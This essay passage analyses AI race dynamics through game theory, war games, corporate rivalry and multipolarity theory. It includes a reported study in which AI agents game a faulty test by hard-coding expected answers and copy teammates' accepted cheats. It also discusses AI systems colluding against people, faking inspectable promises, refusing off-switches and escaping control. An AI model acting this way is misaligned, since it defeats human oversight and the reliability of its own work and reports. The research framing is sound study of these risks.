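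Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Both countries hold back at first, but if one cheats, both race from then on. Suppose each round is a year, AI brings no benefits before AGI, and continued restraint is worth 6 to each country. A country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives that year and 5 if it arrives later, because its rival will have started racing too. If the chance of AGI that year is 10%, cheating is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than restraint, but at 60% it is worth 6.2.

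An agreement might therefore hold while AGI is distant and fail as it approaches. It would fail sooner if cheating took more than a year to discover. In the full version of the model, restraint is easier to sustain if careful development also brings greater benefits before AGI arrives.

The RAND model identifies which factors matter but cannot show which game the United States and China are playing, because nobody knows the real values of A, B, x and c. It also assumes that both governments agree on those values. In the model, a country that falls behind can only speed up, not sabotage or attack its rival.

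### When sabotage is one of the choices

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) includes both. The players are again the United States and China. In the simplest version, which they play once, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each sabotages the other.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition less stable: "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a first strike. Only a final addition, accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, may give them reason to cooperate in limiting the spread of AGI. Such dangers include misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI that does not do what its developers intended.

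This is a bleaker view of sabotage than the one behind MAIM, in which the threat alone is supposed to deter. In Root's basic game, both countries carry out the sabotage and end up poorer. That result could change if sabotage were likely enough to lead to war, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous sabotage is to the country that carries it out.

Root also reaches a different conclusion from Abraham and colleagues about the effect of repeated play. Repetition encourages cooperation when players can punish cheating and do not know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The prospect of a wonder weapon could undermine cooperation in a similar way, because a country that expected to get one would have less reason to fear punishment. Repeated dealings between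 the United States and China therefore cannot be counted on to calm the race.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

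They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. A government that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

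Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They seem to intend 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for the one that holds back, although their printed table has these two reversed. With the intended payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

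That conclusion depends on the victim's payoff being only slightly worse than the payoff from a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman assume that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes for a state. If the victim's payoff were −50 instead of 0, the required confidence would rise to 86%.

In one of their own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10% before restraint made sense. The case that both countries would be better off without a race is therefore stronger than the case that weak inspections could prevent one.

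Katzke and Futerman also have a practical reason to be hopeful about inspections. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and can check it without learning other secrets. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. A superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and, until it succeeded, would not be part of the wider economy. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

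### How bad a catastrophe must be to justify a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when selfish states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model losing is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Loss of control harms each state by an amount C.

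Suppose the states are evenly matched, and racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%:

1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
2. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).
3. The two are equal when C is about 1.6.

In the model, each state will pause if the other does, provided that losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, so pausing is the better choice in that case only if losing control is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races.

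The results differ if one state is well ahead. The second column assumes that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Result | Evenly matched | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both pause only if they trust each other | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
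| Both pause without needing trust | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In this model, evenly matched states need either trust or a much greater fear of catastrophe to show restraint. A clear leader can more easily be careful, though its rival may then try to overtake it. A smaller prize makes restraint easier in both cases. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe victory, the lowest threshold for evenly matched states would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

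The word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the race, but does so safely, and in the harshest version the other gets nothing. The expected loser would therefore still have the motive for preventive attack that the commitment-problem model describes, but Roussel and colleagues give it no way to attack. Their results support a slower, more careful race better than they support a lasting ban.

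They also argue that people increasingly see loss of control as a grave danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that American or Chinese leaders consider the danger 1.6 times as important as winning.

### American advisers in imagined crises

War games can reveal considerations that the designers of a model left out. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After" series. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the American president's senior security advisers. They discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again.

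*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about an AI race. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected one favoured more aggressive action and were more willing to consider measures that could destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This fits the formal models, in which whether restraint makes sense depends on how much a competitor expects to gain from being first and how serious it thinks the shared danger is.

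*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario in the series, with a total of 50 participants. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted China's help at once to stop it from spreading, but they could not pursue both responses.

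In the second half of the game, players learned that AI agents outside human control had carried out the attack. A government that had already mobilized against China would have made an enemy of the country whose help it most needed. Sabotage of AI projects could cause similar mistakes, since a victim may not be able to tell an attack from an accident.

The published reports cover only a small part of the series. A third report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, covers ten exercises with 119 participants, but its subject is a virus designed with AI. Because the exercises have no Chinese team, they can show what American advisers might recommend, but not how China would respond or whether war would follow. The 50 participants in the four runs about the cyberattack were 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials.

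### Four teams that became two blocs

The main study with more than two players is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

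Teams try to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a law, stealing a rival's research or blockading a port. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

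The games often became races between two national blocs, in which each government worked with its own country's companies. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind launched cyber or military attacks to stop the leader from finishing. A few games included nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, which included invading to seize its factories.

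Agreements to slow AI development or carry it out jointly were rare, and usually at least one team secretly broke them. No team chose to delay its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The facilitators also noticed that military build-ups were sometimes less destabilizing than cyber build-ups. They suggest this was because rivals could see the military ones.

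Running the war games made the facilitators more worried about war. They came to think that a good outcome usually requires a prior agreement that whoever wins will let other states stay independent. But they ran into the commitment problem again, because they could not say what would stop a winner from breaking that promise.

These findings are suggestive, but they cannot show how likely an attack is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games included one, and the facilitators completed written records for only 17 of the 43. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study from their own recollections and notes. The rules also favour instability, because new AI systems create problems that reduce global stability unless players deal with them.

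The players were mostly Americans and Europeans, and many worked on AI or were training to. They tended to portray China as careful and consistent, which may reflect their own views more than how China would act. Like Payne's language models, the players faced no real consequences for starting a war.

### What a third power might change

*Intelligence Rising* has four teams, but the companies generally side with their governments, so the game hardly tests a multipolar world. Early versions had other teams as well. Those that neither did advanced AI research nor governed a company doing it had little effect on the outcome. This suggests that weak states would matter little in an AI race, but it does not show what would happen if three or four states had comparable AI.

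In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and a single failure spoiled the outcome for everyone. If each system had an 85% chance of being safe, as in the moratorium model, two systems would both be safe 72% of the time, and four would all be safe 52% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder, citing earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The trust dilemma shows one way this could happen. In the first example, a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the others will too. Suppose one racer is enough to ruin an agreement, and the state is 90% confident that each rival, considered separately, will hold back. With three rivals, it can be 73% confident that all of them will hold back. With four,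 its confidence falls to 66%, so it should race.

But more players could also make racing less attractive, as the optimists expect, and none of these models includes that possibility. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of just over 1 removes the gain from racing alone. Three rivals could impose it together by contributing 0.4 each, even if none would impose all of it by itself. Whether they would do so depends on how well each resists the temptation to leave the penalty to the others.

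## Companies and AI systems as the competing powers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another in strength than any group of states competing in AI, and each has reason to fear that another will gain a permanent lead. In 1914 such fears were dangerous partly because the great powers had no authority above them, whereas companies in one country are subject to the same courts, regulators and police.

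### Rivals under one legal system

A court can solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example of a declining state and a rising one, both preferred a lasting 60–40 split to war, but the rising state would gain 3 by breaking the agreement a year later. A court that could fine it more than 3 would make its promise credible. The declining state could then count on 6 from peace, compared with 5 from attacking.

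Unlike states, companies can also buy one another. In February 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but OpenAI's board refused. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had supplied training data to several of Meta's rivals, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees to obtain trade secrets.

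Developers also compete through politics. In August 2025, backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into a political fund that favours light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Moves like these can hold back a rival before it becomes too strong, so competitors still have some motive to act preventively. But the target can go to court, and sabotage would be a crime.

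The law is an imperfect restraint on competing AI companies. A lawsuit can take years, while a lead in AI may matter within months. American competition law would also forbid two companies from agreeing to divide a market 60–40, so the kind of deal that would keep the peace between states could be illegal between companies. And courts would no longer be able to restrain a company whose AI was powerful enough to defy the government.

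### Copying a rival's model

Companies in different countries have no common court with real power over them, and their disputes are harder to settle. The best-documented disputes concern distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June it accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

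The accusers are competitors with money at stake. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the method has legitimate uses but objects to competitors using it without permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much of China's progress depends on copying.

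A trailing company that copies the leader's models has a reason not to attack the leader, because it benefits from copying only while those models keep running and improving. But the leader expects copying to shrink its lead, so it has a reason to act early by closing accounts or asking its government for help.

Governments have already joined this dispute. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A commercial dispute can therefore add to tension between two states, although neither government has treated distillation as a reason for war.

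### Financial ties as a kind of chain-ganging

AI companies also depend on one another's money. A chipmaker may invest in a developer that spends the money on its chips, and a cloud company may guarantee the debts of a business that builds data centres for it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that stress in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to another.

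Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already described growing connections between AI firms.

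Such ties can work somewhat like chain-ganging. Suppose a cloud company would lose 50 if an important customer failed, and could rescue that customer for 30. The company should pay, for the same reason a state may fight to save an ally it needs. A customer that expects a rescue can borrow more recklessly, just as Austria-Hungary could take more risks because Germany backed it.

But a company that shares a partner's losses is not obliged to fight anyone. Alliances widen wars by drawing members into a fight with an ally's enemy, and a developer that cannot pay its debts may have no enemy. Bankruptcy courts can also divide the losses and sometimes keep the business running.

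Financial ties may even discourage attacks. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it, so Google would lose money if it ruined Anthropic. The Bank's warning is about financial losses, and even these have not yet spread far. Companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, but the effects on other markets were limited.

### If governments took over or armed the developers

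Governments might gain control of their AI companies by rescuing them in a severe financial crisis, or take them over for military reasons. Courts would then no longer restrain the rivalry between American and Chinese developers, and sabotage of a data centre could become an act of war. If each country merged its leading developers into a national project, the contest among many companies would become one between two states. Chain-ganging would not arise between them in Waltz's theory, but either state could still have a motive for preventive attack.

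Governments are already buying AI from these companies for military use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites American awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper adds that foreign governments may believe companies and the state are more closely linked than they are. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power. A private company's progress could therefore alarm a foreign government before any takeover.

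Arming several developers would not by itself recreate the conditions of 1914 inside one country. The government would still have authority over them as long as it kept command of its own forces and no developer could defy it.

### Why people and AI systems might fail to reach a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems acting as independent powers. Goldstein assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The AI systems would not need their own government to go to war, since they could also fight a civil war within a human state.

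People would be the declining side in a rivalry with AI systems. AI abilities might grow quickly as developers added computing power or AI improved itself, and stronger systems could demand better terms. People might therefore attack while they could still win, and AI systems that expected this might attack first. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which both sides would prefer to cooperate but each fears what the other will do.

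Some compromises would make the problem worse. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would be weaker from then on, so they would have to trust people not to exploit that weakness. If people allowed AI systems to improve themselves, even a little, those systems would be stronger in the next round of bargaining.

Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and no such war has ever been fought. People who regard AI as a mere tool might not think of bargaining with it.

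People who cannot tell how strong AI will become have less reason to launch a preventive attack out of fear of decline, though they could still start a war through overconfidence.

Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Enemies often stop at lines that both find obvious, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

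That confidence might be hard to gain. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and property and contract rights that would give AI systems more to lose from a war. Goldstein shows how a war could start even if both sides acted rationally, but assumes, without establishing, that AI systems will have certain goals and power.

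### Promises that a rival can inspect

AI systems might be able to make promises that states cannot, because one program can read another before deciding how to act, while nobody can look inside a government to see what it will do in five years. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that read each other could make cooperation stable.

Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. A player that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The two programs are identical, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program will cheat, so the player that switched can get at most 1 and neither has a reason to switch.

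Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, explains why this is fragile. Rewriting a program without changing what it does breaks the match, and proving how an opponent's program will behave is infeasible in practice if the opponent wrote it to mislead. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models make inspection more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers replaced every descriptive name in the code. An error rate of about one in eight is still too high when a mistake could be fatal.

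Glass replaced the programs with strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player could share a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model applied that player's strategy after reading the other's. Of the nine strategies, those that shared with cooperators but not with exploiters generally did best, and the one that always kept everything came last.

In these experiments, each player must follow the strategy it has shown. A real AI system could publish a friendly program and run a different one. The numbers inside a neural network, which determine how it behaves, are also much harder to interpret than ordinary code. An inspector would have to know both what the system would do and that no other system could act in its place.

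If developers solved these problems, the benefits could be large. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents that run AI companies promise not to exceed certain capability thresholds without safeguards, as long as other companies do the same. States might use AI in a similar way. One option Patell and Guest give is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models. A model could keep following such a rule after a change of president, but a president who disliked the rule could have the model retrained.

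AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such threats could enable extortion and brinkmanship. In the earlier dispute over land worth 100, each side expected 30 from war. If one AI system bound itself to fight unless it got at least 65, its rival should accept the remaining 35, since war would bring it only 30. But if both systems made that commitment before learning of the other's, their demands would add up to 130 and they would have to fight.

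### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

People who expect many AI systems to keep one another in check usually assume that the systems fail in different ways. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws, all three will miss only 0.1%. Three copies of one model might all miss the same 10%. Models from different companies may also fail in the same ways, especially if one company trained its model on another's outputs.

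AI systems might also collude. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that better cooperation between agents could harm those outside the group, including people who are less able to use the technology. The same inspectable promises that keep AI systems from fighting one another could help them combine against people. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to coordinate.

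Bad behaviour can spread even without a plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The experiments' designs and predictions were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

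The main results come from several of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

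The reviewer caught all but one of the 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat still broke the rule. An AI system can therefore detect another's misconduct without stopping it from spreading.

In the networks, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

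These agents were teammates, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, and they imitated one another without conspiring. Competing systems might have more reason to expose cheating. The cheating was also limited, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

Variety among AI models might help. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists copying cheats in one setting may not resist in another.

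## Whether spreading AI power among many makes it stable

The hope that AI power would be safest if spread among many resembles an older idea about states. In the 1960s, political scientists debated whether a world with many great powers was more peaceful than a world with two, and they never settled the question.

### More powers and more pairs

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grows. With many powers, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, so hatred is harder to sustain. Each government also has to divide its attention among more rivals. If keeping up an arms race takes at least 30% of a government's attention, three or four equal powers can still have one, but five cannot, because a government that watches four others equally can give each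 only 25%.

They expected even a system of many powers to break down in the long run, but thought it would last longer than one split into two tight camps and would give time to find a more dependable basis for peace. They also set aside radical changes in weapons, which AI may bring.

Kenneth Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from divided attention, arguing that a government with several rivals to watch is more likely to misjudge one of them. According to Wayman's *Bipolarity and War*, Waltz thought two powers safest because each Cold War superpower could retaliate after an attack and could restrain its own allies. In 1956, for example, the United States reined in Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal.

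Simple arithmetic seems to support Waltz. A system of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which might go to war. If each pair has the same yearly risk r of war, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − (1 − r)^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Powers | Pairs | Chance of war in a year if each pair's risk is 5% | Risk per pair that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
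| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 0.5% |

If going from two powers to five cuts the risk per pair from 5% to 0.5%, the ten pairs together carry a risk of 4.9%, about the same as the original pair. The dispute is therefore over how far the risk per pair falls. With five powers, it has to fall by about nine-tenths to keep the total risk from rising.

In reality, wars between different pairs of powers are not independent. Suppose a single crisis draws all five powers into war in one year out of twenty, and there is no war in the other years. The yearly chance of war is then 5% instead of 40%, but every war involves all five. Alliances can produce this pattern, so counting pairs may overstate the number of wars and understate their size.

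### What the record of wars shows

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted pairs of blocs in the twentieth century and found that years with more pairs tended to be followed by more war over the next five years. The correlation was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.52 when he used increases in the number of pairs instead. Wayman objects that the method gives every bloc equal weight. In 1960, a supposed bloc of Finland and Mongolia raised the count from 45 pairs to 55, as much as NATO did.

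Wayman studied only the major powers, from 1815 to 1965, and called the system multipolar when the two strongest held less than half of the major powers' total capabilities. The system was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years. That is slightly fewer than chance would predict, but the difference is not statistically significant. However, three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, compared with one-quarter in bipolar periods. These figures imply that large wars began about twice as often per year when power was multipolar.

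This conflicts with the Stimson Center paper, which linked multipolarity mainly to small conflicts and civil wars. The two partly cover different wars, since Wayman leaves out civil wars. Wayman's result also shrinks when he changes the cutoff between large and small wars or between the two kinds of system. His multipolar wars include both world wars, which would weigh heavily in any count.

Nearly every study also uses the Cold War as its example of two powers at peace. The Stimson paper points out that nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as bipolarity, so nobody can tell which one kept the peace. Waltz himself wrote in 1993 that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity that a multipolar world lacks. If he was right, the number of AI powers matters less than whether they can still deter one another with nuclear weapons.

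More usefully, Wayman distinguishes the number of powers from how they group themselves. Several strong states can divide into two hostile camps, as they did in the Second World War. He measured grouping by dividing the number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. In the twentieth century, a shift towards more separate groups tended to be followed by less war in the next few years. In the nineteenth century it tended to be followed by more, possibly because governments that expected trouble left their alliances to keep their options open.

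If the AI powers formed two tight camps, they would lose much of the protection that Deutsch and Singer had in mind, because opponents on one issue would be opponents on every issue. Ten AI powers split between an American and a Chinese coalition would in effect be a bipolar system. Deutsch and Singer's argument needs intermediaries with ties to both coalitions. Kazakhstan has such ties, but an intermediary would need more influence than Kazakhstan has.

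### Whether a would-be dominator meets a coalition

Optimists expect AI powers to unite against any one of them that tries to dominate the rest. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner made this argument for three equal powers in 1986. If one attacks another, the third has to help the victim, because otherwise it will soon face a rival with twice its resources. A state that foresees this has little reason to attack.

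Motin (2024) objects in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that the third power might join the attacker instead, leaving the victim without an ally. Motin examined three systems of three powers, one formed by the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great and two from Chinese history before the year 600, and concluded that three-power systems are more warlike than those with two powers or with four or more. Three ancient cases are thin evidence for nuclear-armed states, but three is also the smallest number of powers at which all the others can combine against one.

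When the powers are unequal, Motin agrees with the optimists that the weaker ones will unite against the strongest. Suppose three powers have strengths of 9, 6 and 3, and the winners of a war divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own. The middle power ends with about 7 if it helps the strongest destroy the weakest, but with 12 if it helps the weakest destroy the strongest. The weakest ends with about 5 if it sides with the strongest and 6 if it sides against it. Yet if the two weaker powers fight and win, one ends up twice as strong as the other, which recreates the imbalance. The coalition keeps the peace only if the strongest power expects it to form and therefore doesn't attack.

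Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to begin a major war is the strongest military power once it expects to decline, especially if the decline looks deep and inevitable. With only two great powers, that state can attack when it is about as strong as its rival, but with several it needs marked superiority, because it might have to fight the others together, and even a victory over one could leave it exhausted and still facing the rest.

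The pattern fits some important cases. Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs fought when they were roughly equal, and Copeland treats each as a contest between two powers. He also cites an estimate that Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined. Wayman cites other figures that put Germany and Austria-Hungary together on the weaker side. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and Copeland's account of 1914 depends on the first.

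If Copeland is right, equality among several AI powers would protect against preventive attack. A declining power with four equal rivals would be outmatched four to one if they united, so reasoning like Count Berchtold's would usually lead it to be cautious. But this protection disappears if one power gets far enough ahead. To match four equal rivals combined, it would have to become four times as strong as each of them, which takes two doublings of its relative strength. An AI developer whose systems rapidly improved themselves might manage that before its rivals agreed on a response.

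Secrecy would also weaken the coalition, since governments cannot unite against a bid for dominance they have not noticed. Any weapon that let the leading power defeat its rivals one at a time, before they could help one another, would weaken it too. Even when the danger is clear and there is enough time to act, each government may leave the work to others, as Britain and France did in the 1930s.

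### Zuckerberg's case for giving superintelligence to everyone

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. His alternative is to give billions of people AI agents that pursue their users' goals and check one another, as competitors do in a market. He also thinks it would help to have several leading laboratories whose models have different values. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he worries more about centralization than about any specific risk that others raise.

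Zuckerberg illustrates the idea with lawyers. He argues that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. The example is persuasive, but it depends on a court whose rulings both sides have to accept. States with brilliant strategists don't have to accept a court's ruling, so Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for people and companies under one government.

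Zuckerberg does not extend this argument to rival states. Meta wants the United States and its allies to lead, supports keeping the export controls that slow foreign developers, and opposes any rule that delays American models. Anyone who cites the essay in favour of a balance between the United States and China is arguing for something he does not want.

Shimabukuro (2026) recounts a different objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralized AI, that a balance of power among a system's users is not a balance of power over the system itself. If every personal agent ran on Meta's machines under Meta's licence, Meta could change or withdraw them all. Zuckerberg offers some protection against this, including a private mode that even Meta could not see into, a return to releasing some models openly, and a board with power over the safety rules for new releases.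 Open release best addresses Goertzel's objection, because people who have the chips can keep running a released model whatever Meta decides.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television drama, where one ruling family holds nearly all of them until the family splits and each side keeps its own dragons. The example is fictional, but it captures a concern that the lawyers do not, which is that sharing a weapon evenly does not give its holders a reason to live in peace.

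In the essay, Zuckerberg concedes that an AI system improving itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Such a system could outweigh everybody else while using a small part of the world's computing power. At 100 times the efficiency, 1% of the world's computing power does slightly more work than the other 99%.

His answer is that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that most computing power should go to people's own goals. Giving people most of the computing power does not help much in his own example. If people directed 90% of the world's computing and a self-improving system used the remaining 10%, the system would still have about eleven times as much effective power as people's machines. People would be safe only if its discoveries also reached those machines quickly. He also says that a laboratory that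 held back from self-improvement would fall behind, which gives each laboratory a reason to hurry.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A lead that disappears in weeks cannot shift power very far, so it gives rivals little reason to attack. Zuckerberg writes that developers copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is valuable. Leads between countries seem to be longer. Parekh estimates that the United States is nine months ahead of China. The best downloadable models come mostly from Chinese developers and are also some months behind the best American models.

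Rivals can also stay level without copying each other. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them while testing unreleased models, so neither can have learned of them from the other's products. This is good evidence that the leading companies are close in ability, at least in this kind of work, but weak evidence about states, because both companies are American and both told the American government first.

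A short lag between the leading AI developer and its rivals makes domination harder, but it also leaves everyone less time to repair the weaknesses the leader finds. The announcement provides a rough example. The two companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. A foreign developer nine months behind might find the same weaknesses around September, after that switch, while one three months behind might find them in March, possibly before it. Organisations that take longer to switch would be exposed in either case.

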